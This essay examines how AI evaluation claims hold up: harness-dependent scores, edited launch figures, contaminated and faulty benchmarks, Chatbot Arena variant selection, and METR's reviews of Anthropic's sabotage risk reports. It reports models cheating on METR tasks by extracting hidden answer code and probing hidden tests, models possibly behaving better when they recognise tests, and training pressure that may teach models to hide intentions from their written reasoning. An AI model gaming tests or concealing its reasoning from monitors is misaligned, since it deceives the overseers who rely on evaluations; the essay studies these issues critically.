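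In its guidance to outside evaluators, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible harness for claims about what a model can do, and a shared harness or fixed set of harnesses for claims that one model beats another. Its launch table for Astra didn't follow this advice and put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote on Astra's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's coverage had repeated the comparison without explaining the difference. The like-for-like scores, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, still show a very large improvement.

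In the same table, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. According to The Next Web, Nvidia has since built a harness in which that model clears every level. A customer who read the table as a ranking of what the models could do would have badly underestimated Opus 5.

Outside tests of Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 mostly confirmed OpenAI's own result. OpenAI reported that the model solved 57.9% of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026) got 59% in the tests for its general index and 56% when it ran the model in OpenAI's Codex. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so the three figures are within about two tasks of one another. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* gives margins of error of roughly 2.5 to 4 points for individual models, so the agreement is about as close as anyone could expect.

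More surprisingly, OpenAI reported a higher score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (55.8%) than Artificial Analysis measured (52%). OpenAI's own model led by 2 points in OpenAI's table and by 7 in Artificial Analysis's results. A developer trying to make its competitor look bad would have reported a lower score for it. OpenAI may not have run every rival model itself, though, since its 19.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is identical to the figure on Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

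Scores on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 fit better with the usual suspicion that developers favor their own models. In R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), OpenAI's figures for three Claude models are all lower than Anthropic's: 78.9% against 82.7% for Opus 4.8, 84.3% against 88.0% for Mythos 5, and 83.4% against 84.3% for Fable 5. OpenAI scored its own GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8%. Sol leads Mythos 5 by 4.5 points on OpenAI's figures, but by only 0.8 points if Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 is used instead. Anthropic's scores came from a harness called mini-SWE-agent, so a difference in harness could explain the gap without any bias.

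An outsider can make scores easier to compare by running all the models in one harness. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists Sol at 85.8% in the Terminus 2 harness, 3 points below OpenAI's figure. On 1 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the page, 0.4 points ahead of Astra. That gap is about a third of one task, which is too small to be a good reason for choosing one model over the other.

The harness made a bigger difference to GPT-5.5's score on version 2.0. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2*, a copy of the public leaderboard, lists the model at 82.0% in Codex, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists it at 73.2% in Terminus 2.

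| Model and benchmark | Developer's score, or score with its own tools | Outside score, or score in a common harness | Known or likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | About 25% | About 10% | Model version, computing and problems all differed |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.0% | 73.2% | Harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 85.8% | Probably harness |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 56% and 59% | Harness and chance |
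| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% | Harness |

Averaging these gaps would not give a fair estimate of the typical exaggeration, because large gaps attract attention and matching scores rarely make the news. A fair estimate would require an outside test of every score that developers published over some period.

### Scores that change after publication

An outside score is also useful because the developer can't edit it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed several scores in its Astra announcement after publishing it on 3 September. Forlini compared archived copies of the post and found five altered metrics, according to The Next Web. OpenAI changed Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two other changes raised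 Anthropic's scores, so the edits didn't all favour OpenAI.

Before publication, OpenAI sent journalists a draft that gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the score at the highest effort setting and 99.9% is the best score at any setting. OpenAI probably just switched from the first figure to the second, which would fit its stated policy of reporting maximums.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a score. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company re-runs tests under different conditions until the number improves. They also complained that OpenAI's system card didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test.

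The number of test items matters for judging OpenAI's explanation. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a second run could easily come out at 2%. With 2,000 items, the standard error is less than half a point, and luck would be a poor explanation for a difference that large.

Artificial Analysis tests hallucination with questions about factual knowledge, and found that the rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. On OpenAI's test, which seems to cover false claims the model makes about its own abilities, the rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. The levels aren't comparable, but both tests showed a large improvement. A customer learns more from these two results than from a second run of OpenAI's test, because anyone who saw only the 4.2% might conclude that Astra rarely makes things up.

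Outside evaluators revise their results as well. Artificial Analysis first gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That matched Astra's predecessor and was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Within days, Astra was tied with Fable 5.1 at 53, six points ahead of its predecessor. The models hadn't changed, but Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index, adding Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a test of office workflows, and Astra does especially well on both. There were good reasons for the rebuild, including the workflow benchmark's private test set, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of tests.

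By late November 2026, two newer models had overtaken GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and Astra 64.1%, a gap of only about two tasks between first and third place. Artificial Analysis also offers a version 4.1, which scores the same 66 tasks with updated verifiers (the programs that check the answers). With scores this close, changing the verifiers could reorder the top three.

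### One model with three time horizons

METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 roughly halved when METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. Cheating was a harder problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, when METR detected more of it than in any public model it had tested in the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

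METR worked out the length of task that Sol could complete half the time in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each treatment involves an assumption that can't be tested with the data. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task properly, when it may have found a shortcut first. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model this capable, and this is why the interval is so wide.

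METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. METR deserves credit for publishing them all, since 11.3 hours on its own would have looked like an ordinary result. Two evaluators with the same records could have published estimates that differed more than twentyfold without either making an arithmetic mistake.

METR judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. That was reasonable given how little its own measurement could show, but it made METR's conclusion partly dependent on the developer's figures. A reader who treats OpenAI's scores and METR's conclusion as independent evidence is counting some of the evidence twice.

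METR also corrected its statistical model of time horizons in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would turn five hours into four, a small change compared with the uncertainty about Sol. But more testing in the same framework can't remove a modelling error, because every new estimate would share it.

### Subjects that developers leave out

Outside evaluators can also study things the developer hasn't measured or reported. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined who evaluates what, using 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of those later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 from developers testing their own models, and 20 from developers testing both their own models and other companies'.

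The study covers seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content. The researchers scored each report on each subject, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. First-party reports averaged 0.77. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 and scored higher on all seven subjects.

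Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party papers on each subject and kept only those that were peer-reviewed. A published paper about bias will almost certainly explain how it tested for bias, whereas a release report has to cover everything about a model and gets a zero for each subject it skips. The scores also reflect how fully a report describes its tests, rather than how good those tests are. Some of the many researchers disclose that they had worked on models or evaluations the study covers.

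The findings on individual subjects are more useful than the averages. Developers and third parties both paid most attention to sensitive content, perhaps because offensive output can embarrass a company. Developers' reporting on environmental impact dropped sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One of the ten people the researchers interviewed from organisations that develop models said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Measuring environmental impact is hard, but several developers had done it before, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why they stopped.

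Bias testing shows what outside evaluators can add to a developer's own measurements. Meta reported detailed bias tests for its early Llama models but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Independent researchers can test for bias themselves, because they only need to ask the model questions and compare its answers. But they tend to choose popular models. American models received the most third-party attention, followed by Chinese ones, and many others received little.

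Outsiders can find out much less about labour. Only 8% of the first-party reports, about 15 of the 186, mentioned the people who prepared data or moderated content, and third parties had published almost nothing on the subject. No test of a model's answers will show how many people labelled its training data, where they lived or what they earned. Energy use is similarly hard to assess, because its effect depends partly on where the data centre is, and one interviewee said some computing providers won't disclose even a zip code. Outside researchers have very little to evaluate on these subjects until the developer releases its records.

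## What do shared benchmarks contribute, and how are they distorted?

Outsiders don't need a developer's records to measure how well its model does a fixed set of tasks. If everyone uses the same tasks and scoring rule, outsiders can also compare models from companies that don't share their work with each other. But when customers and investors read the resulting ranking, companies have a reason to improve their place in it by any means the rules allow, including ones that don't make the model better.

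### The common-task method

In 1966 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Researchers at the time made many similarly ambitious promises and kept few of them. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded much of the work, needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the approach now called the Common Task Framework, as Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*.

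A benchmark of this kind has four parts. It starts with a narrow task, such as naming the digit in a small picture of handwriting. The organisers collect a dataset and split it into training and test examples. A metric turns each system's answers on the test examples into a score, and a public leaderboard ranks the systems by score. On MNIST, the handwriting benchmark, the best methods now get about 99.87% of the digits right, so its scores no longer separate good methods from one another.

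Under these rules, a researcher can think a rival is a fraud and still accept the rival's score. Both had the same training examples, neither saw the test answers, and the same formula produced both scores. The researcher only has to trust whoever keeps the test. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize for models that predict the shapes of proteins. The models had far outperformed earlier methods on CASP, a benchmark challenge begun in 1994, so biologists didn't have to take the developers' word for how good they were.

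Language models have weakened this arrangement. Their developers choose their own training data, rarely describe it fully, and take much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also published. Whether a model was trained on the test therefore depends on how carefully its developer filtered the data. Rivals have to take that filtering on trust, which is the kind of thing the method was meant to avoid.

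### What a score can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat benchmarks like psychological tests. A score describes only how a model did on one set of questions. Any broader conclusion needs extra assumptions, which they set out for five kinds of conclusion. The table applies their scheme to a coding benchmark.

| Inference | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would score about the same on new tasks of this kind | The model is independent of the test tasks; the tasks are independent samples from one source; there are enough of them |
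| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other coding benchmarks | Performance holds up on related tasks and data; other metrics give a similar picture |
| Conceptualization | It is good at software engineering | The tasks capture the essentials of the job and cover its range; the metric reflects good work |
| Predictability | No model could do much better on these tasks | The models tried are varied enough and had enough data; no relevant information is missing |
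| Decision | A company should use it | The rule for deciding reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly, and has no harmful side effects |

Conclusions further down the table generally require more of these conditions to hold. A company that buys a coding model because of its score relies on most of them, usually without having checked any.

The best-studied example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs sort into 1,000 categories. Reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. By then researchers had reused the same test photographs for years and might have adapted their methods to them. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original procedure and ran the old models on them. The models' accuracy was about 11% to 14% lower, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for the newer models, which had the most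 opportunity to adapt, so Recht's team attributed it to slight differences in how the new photographs were selected rather than to adaptation.

ImageNet scores are therefore much better evidence of which model is better than of how often either will be right. They help researchers decide which methods to pursue, but are less useful for judging whether a model is good enough for a particular job, which depends on the score itself rather than the ranking. Even the ranking becomes doubtful when some developers can do things that others can't.

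### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, which became the most influential chatbot ranking, has no fixed questions. Visitors type in whatever they like, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better answer. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each chatbot *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and puts its chance of beating chatbot *j* at π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). On the published scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes.

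Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about 2 million of these contests. They found that some developers were testing many unreleased variants at once under false names and could then choose which one to make public. They counted 27 variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, along with 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

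Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected maximum of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-rated variant will be rated about 20 points too high on average. This inflation grows more slowly as variants are added, from about 6 points with two variants to 15 with ten and only 22 with fifty.

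An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069. Each rating had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. Four other models ranked between the two copies. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which got ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

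LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the margins of error around 1052 and 1069 overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can keep the better of two noisy ratings benefits from the noise. LMArena also says that any developer may test as many variants as the site can handle, under a policy it has published since March 2024. By its count, which includes vision models, Cohere had nine models in pre-release testing in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes with those developers.

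The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In the summary of Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in their main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena objects that the gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose themselves. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the variants were equally good, that would imply a rating error of about 5 points, half the error in the worked example. I'd put more weight on these smaller numbers than on the simulation, but an 11-point lead can still move a model up a place or two in a crowded ranking.

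LMArena's strongest point is that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes dilute the early ones. If a variant gained 20 points by luck over its first 2,000 votes, the expected excess falls to 10 points after 2,000 votes from new users and to 2 points after 18,000. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. That is a sensible change, but if the rating still counts the old votes, half the excess in this example would remain when the label was removed.

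Fresh votes also don't remove a lead that comes from real differences between variants. If one of the 27 writes in a style that arena voters like, it will keep its lead however many of them vote. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since the arena has helped a developer find its best model. But it is the best model for these voters, and concluding that it is also the best for other uses requires extrapolation.

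### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, for example, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with scores from a different version of the model. Meta's announcement, which Simon Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, gave an arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version took second place in the arena, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

Users started asking questions within days. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in these contests the model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and promised to update its policies. When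 LMArena rated the version that Meta had released, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been around for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Random error can't explain a fall of that size. Meta had tuned a model for the human judges, and readers of the leaderboard couldn't tell that it wasn't the model Meta had released. A few weeks later, LMArena first replied publicly to Singh and colleagues, saying that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. That policy hadn't prevented the Maverick episode. Willison thought the reply missed the main problem, which is that developers can drop their failed variants without making the scores public. The public would learn something about how well a company builds models if it knew that 26 attempts had done worse than the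 one on the leaderboard.

### Who gets the questions

A developer that enters more models in the arena receives more of the public's questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Testing more variants was one cause, and another was that the arena showed some companies' models far more often. A single model from OpenAI or Google could appear in up to 34% of a day's contests, whereas the highest share for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

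LMArena complained that the paper gave open models a share of only 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the paper's figure of about 9% covers only "fully open-source" models, a narrower category than open-weight. Adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

To find out how much arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% arena data. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. The copies' win rate against Llama was 23.5% with no arena data, 42.7% with 30%, and 49.9% with 70%. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the arena data hadn't made the models better in general.

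LMArena replied that ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts judged by a model, isn't the same as the arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate almost perfectly with the arena's, but that correlation was measured on models that mostly weren't trained to do well on ArenaHard. Training could improve a model's ratings from GPT-4o, the judge, more than its ratings from people. The experiment is good evidence that arena data can produce a large, narrow gain, but weak evidence of how far that gain would move a model up the real leaderboard.

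### Answers in the training data

Contamination is a worse problem for fixed tests than for the arena, which keeps receiving new questions. One early way to measure it was to write a second test. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems with answers. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, about a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points in the final version of the study, and the models that could more easily reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops. The leading models of the time showed little sign of the problem.

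The most prominent recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was at the time, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Since the projects are public, a web search will usually find the fix a human programmer wrote.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required adding a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name.

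Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 may have been good guesses, but memorization could plausibly raise a score by as much as six months of reported progress did.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and could use up to 15 turns to draw details out of each model. A separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models had memorised something. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for a task, down to the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

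This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions, and OpenAI reported the problem in its own model too. But the company published examples, not the share of tasks that each model had memorized, so nobody can work out a corrected score. Recitation is also an imperfect measure of the effect on scores, because a model may be able to quote a fix that it could have written anyway, or benefit from having seen one that it can't quote. The GSM1k approach measures that effect more directly, but it requires writing a whole new test that is exactly as hard as the old one.

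### Tasks that were wrong from the start

As part of its audit, OpenAI also had at least six experienced programmers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one task, for example, a correct fix would fail unless it gave a new function the name `get_annotation`. In nearly a fifth of the 138, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One such task was taken from a change that fixed three separate problems, and it tested for all three although its description mentioned only one.

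The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and the faulty tasks make up 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16.4%. If none of those 82 could be solved fairly, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best model was already at 80.9%. Progress had slowed, and models were mostly reaching the limit of the test, which could easily be mistaken for the limit of their ability. The same mistake is possible with any task that every model fails, as the predictability row of the table suggests.

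These faults remained despite an earlier check. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove bad tasks from an older benchmark, and had three experts examine each of 1,699 candidate tasks. After the 2026 audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, while human programmers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249.

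The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that failed the 30% OpenAI considers broken could score no more than 70%, so the leading model must have passed some of them, amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. The human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, which isn't quite enough to explain the score above 70%. The rest may come from lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or from remembered solutions. OpenAI's contamination probe had found some leaks in SWE-bench Pro, though fewer and milder than in Verified.

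Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, the benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43.

| Benchmark | Problem | Who reported it | How long it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | Contamination | Scale AI researchers | Over two years |
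| Chatbot Arena | Choosing among private variants | A rival developer's staff and academics | About a year after LMArena published its policy |
| Chatbot Arena | A tuned Maverick that wasn't the released model | Users, then LMArena | Days |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faulty tests, contamination | OpenAI, which made it | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | Faulty tasks | OpenAI, which had recommended it | About five months after the recommendation |
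| FrontierMath | Errors in problems | Epoch AI, which made it | 19 months after the first announcement |

Only the Maverick problem came to light quickly, and it was the one that ordinary users could notice by comparing two chatbots. Finding a bad programming task takes hours of skilled work, and most of the reports came from organisations that had made the benchmark or competed on it. SWE-bench Verified's tasks were public, so critics without a stake could always check them, but few could have paid six programmers to review each one. That cost is falling because models can now do much of the inspection, according to OpenAI.

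### Reruns, fresh tasks and transcripts

An independent rerun is the most obvious way to check a published score. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 and fixed some faults in the testing software along the way. That is good evidence that OpenAI ran the benchmark properly, but CAIS used the same tasks, so its rerun did not correct the faults in the tasks themselves.

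Fresh tasks protect better against memorised answers, but they can include repeats of earlier ones. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations from the arena and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. A company with a large store of one month's questions therefore already has some of the next month's.

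Changing the questions also makes it harder to compare models over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that left the arena early is rated on the older mixture, however well it might have handled Russian. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had practically stopped appearing, although LMArena's public code listed only 47 as retired. In a small simulation, they found that removing one of four models halfway through a change in the mixture changed the final ranking. LMArena has since said it will clearly mark retired models.

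Published transcripts let readers see why a model won, as they did with Maverick. They are probably the most informative thing a benchmark's operators can release, because reading the answers can reveal a problem that isn't visible in thousands of votes. But a transcript contains the question, so publishing it makes that question available to every developer.

### The price of a secret test

Publishing a benchmark's tasks means models may learn the answers, but keeping them secret prevents readers from checking whether the tasks are any good. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluator" for any organisation that hides some or all of its testing process, and includes Chatbot Arena along with companies that write their own secret questions.

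When a test is secret, readers can't check its problems for errors. SWE-bench Verified is public, so anyone who doubts OpenAI's audit can look up the task that requires `get_annotation` and see that the description never mentions it. Readers of FrontierMath scores, by contrast, had to trust Epoch that its problems were sound, and later that 42% of them had needed attention. Epoch deserves credit for disclosing this, but for 19 months the people best able to find the errors were mostly those who had made or commissioned the problems.

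Some organizations that keep their benchmark tasks secret try to compensate by publishing the procedure. Iterate.ai, a company that sells AI software to businesses, hasn't released the 128 office tasks in its benchmark but has released the scoring rules and algorithms. *IB²*, a paper by its staff (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), acknowledges that readers can't refute results from a private test and describes the closed set of tasks as one of the benchmark's two main weaknesses.

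Their openness about method has some value. They ran one model through two hosting companies and got scores of 26.12 and 62.25, and they could trace part of the difference to the first host's limit of four images per request, since some tasks needed up to thirteen. A reader who knows the procedure can ask whether other benchmarks check for that. But the faults OpenAI found were in individual tasks, and a published procedure wouldn't have exposed any of them.

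Test questions also become less secret with use. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's computers, and Singh and colleagues point out that developers who host their own models can collect every arena prompt they receive. Iterate.ai accepts only hosts eligible for an arrangement to keep no data. This is a reasonable precaution, but it relies on a promise instead of a technical guarantee, so rivals again have to trust one another.

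Keeping only part of the test secret, as Epoch did with the solutions to 50 FrontierMath problems, is a good compromise. But the secret part must be fairly large for a comparison with the exposed part to reveal contamination. Suppose a model solves about 60% of 300 exposed problems and 60% of 50 held-out ones. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 7.5 points, so a gap of less than about 15 points could easily be chance. With 500 held-out problems, the standard error would be 3.6 points, and a gap of 7 or 8 points would be suspicious.

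Benchmark maintainers could also publish secret tasks when they retire them. Outsiders could then find faults, though late, and maintainers who expected this scrutiny would have more reason to check the tasks first. The drawback is the cost of replacing the tasks, which is modest for school arithmetic and high for problems that only a professional mathematician can write.

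## What does adversarial review of developers' claims find?

Benchmarks can't test every claim that developers make. When Anthropic argues that a model is very unlikely to sabotage the company's work, it combines test results with staff surveys and assumptions about training. No single score can show whether that argument is sound, so someone has to check it for mistakes. In adversarial review, people try to show that a claim is wrong or that a system fails. They may criticise a draft, attack the model themselves, or investigate an accident.

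### Anthropic's sabotage reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether its own models might sabotage its work, for example by hiding a flaw in code or poisoning a later model's training data. The report concluded that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. This conclusion relied on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it was bad at hiding its reasoning, and it probably had no stable dangerous goals.

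Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, a critique by its own stress-testing team, and sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR's analysis would depend on.

In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, and a clean record of its reasoning is then much weaker evidence that it has no bad intentions. Anthropic revised parts of its report and later described the issue in the system card for another model.

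A developer's first answer can be wrong even if nobody lied. Anthropic apparently didn't know some of what it had done in training until an outsider asked a follow-up question. But METR couldn't check most answers except by asking such questions. It had planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's replies, to see whether their accounts matched, but had completed only one interview by the time it published.

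METR agreed that the risk was low, but its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could be reasoning towards bad ends without putting it into words, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. An earlier version of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections, and the published version has 3 and 9. METR added some objections along the way and Anthropic answered others in conversation, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much Anthropic fixed.

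The next review, of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, raised more objections. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's main evidence that the model wasn't too capable was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But according to the model's system card, three of the 16 had originally called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

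The five may well have misunderstood the question. But METR pointed out that the follow-up could have put pressure on them, and without a description of how Anthropic conducted it, readers can't tell whether it did. If Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers were unwelcome, it would also have corrected mistakes in only one direction.

METR's other major objection was that the model might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. METR doubted that the tests were sensitive enough, citing misbehaviour found elsewhere. In its own time-horizon tests, for instance, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

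Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some answers raised some of METR's concerns and lowered others. Anthropic privately admitted that an experiment testing whether the model could do suspicious side tasks without attracting attention had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

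Anthropic revised its report within three weeks of first sharing it, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. In one of them, METR had asked Anthropic to state in testable terms which abilities sabotage would require. The two major disagreements remained. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which objections the revision removed.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion again, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is sensible to use this evidence, but it is available only after release, when reviewers can no longer prevent the harm they are looking for.

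### A right conclusion with a bad argument

In May 2026 METR published a harsher review of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

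METR agreed with Anthropic's answer, but its more useful finding was that Anthropic's way of reaching that answer wasn't reliable and might give a wrong answer about the next model. METR also objected that Anthropic had looked mostly at the point where AI fully automates research, and had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before then. METR repeated this objection in the updated version of its review, which took account of Anthropic's planned changes.

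Six months later, the objection looked right. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Anthropic invited METR to look into that claim. METR spent 11 weeks on it, with access to staff, internal test scores, and data on training.

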